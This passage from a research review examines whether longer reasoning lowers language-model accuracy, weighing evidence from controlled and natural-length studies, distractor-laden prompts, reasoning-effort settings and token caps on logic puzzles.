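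Claude Opus 4's falling accuracy on counting questions is therefore good evidence that asking for more reasoning can cause errors. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% is much weaker evidence, because it did not appear in the controlled setup. The decline on logic puzzles is also much weaker evidence, because it was consistent only when models chose their own reasoning length. Gema and colleagues suggest that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own length, but confusion would explain the difference equally well. Li and colleagues' penalty cut reasoning on logic puzzles by 22% without improving accuracy, which also suggests that length was not the main problem, although they used a different model.

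Nohara and colleagues cite Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who found that making a fixed model reason for longer than usual can lower its accuracy. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) derives a formula in which error grows as reasoning becomes longer or shorter than it was in training. Forcing a model to reason for longer may therefore do harm because the length is unfamiliar, as with looped networks that fail when run for more iterations than in training. Varying the penalty during training is a better test, since each model is then trained at the length it uses.

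### Later models

No one appears to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tasks on later models. The closest follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), added irrelevant documents, old chats or misleading text to 11 existing tests. Misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. Longer answers were less accurate on every test when distractors were present, but the pattern was mixed without them. Lee and colleagues ranked answers by length, as in Gema and colleagues' natural setup, so confusion could again explain part of the trend.

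Studies that vary the reasoning effort setting give better evidence about cause, and they mostly find that more reasoning helps, up to a point. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 forecast world events more accurately at higher settings, with little further gain at the top of the range. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on words such as "here", whose meaning depends on context. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 out of 1 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest setting, but Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models did slightly worse at their highest settings than at lower ones.

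Some open models lose accuracy more steadily as reasoning effort increases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), gpt-oss-120b's average error in rating software tests rose from 14.0 at low effort to 15.8 at high effort, while the GPT-5 models mostly improved. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that more effort usually made models more reliable but made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Inverse scaling still occurs in later models, but it depends on the model and the task.

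### Distraction and necessary steps

Shorter reasoning helps most clearly when the question takes almost no work to answer and the prompt contains something misleading. The answer to the counting questions is always two, and further reasoning gives the model more chances to use the irrelevant numbers. Gema and colleagues found a similar effect in the grade predictions. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor of the real grades, but with more reasoning it relied more on sleep and stress, which predict grades poorly.

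Researchers can often reduce distraction without shortening the reasoning. When the prompt included 8 or 16 example students with their real grades, longer reasoning did little or no harm to most models' grade predictions. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an extra reward for identifying the useful information in a prompt. Its average score on prompts with misleading text rose from 24.6 to 33.4. When they rewarded only correct answers, it reached 31.5. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models that did worse with longer reasoning until training rewarded the quality of the reasoning. The retrained model reached 76.5% without a penalty on overthinking and 77.1% with one.

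Shortening a model's reasoning does harm when it removes steps the answer depends on. Gema and colleagues estimate that each deduction in a logic puzzle takes about 100 tokens. At that rate, filling in a 5 × 5 grid takes 25 deductions, or about 2,500 tokens, and an 8 × 8 grid takes about 6,400. A cap of 4,096 tokens is enough for grids up to 6 × 6 but not for a complete 7 × 7 grid, which takes about 4,900. The model might still answer if the question needs only a few cells, or if it can make some deductions without writing them down. A test on small puzzles would not reveal that the cap was too low. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues' 8-layer network handled familiar lengths perfectly but failed on longer ones.
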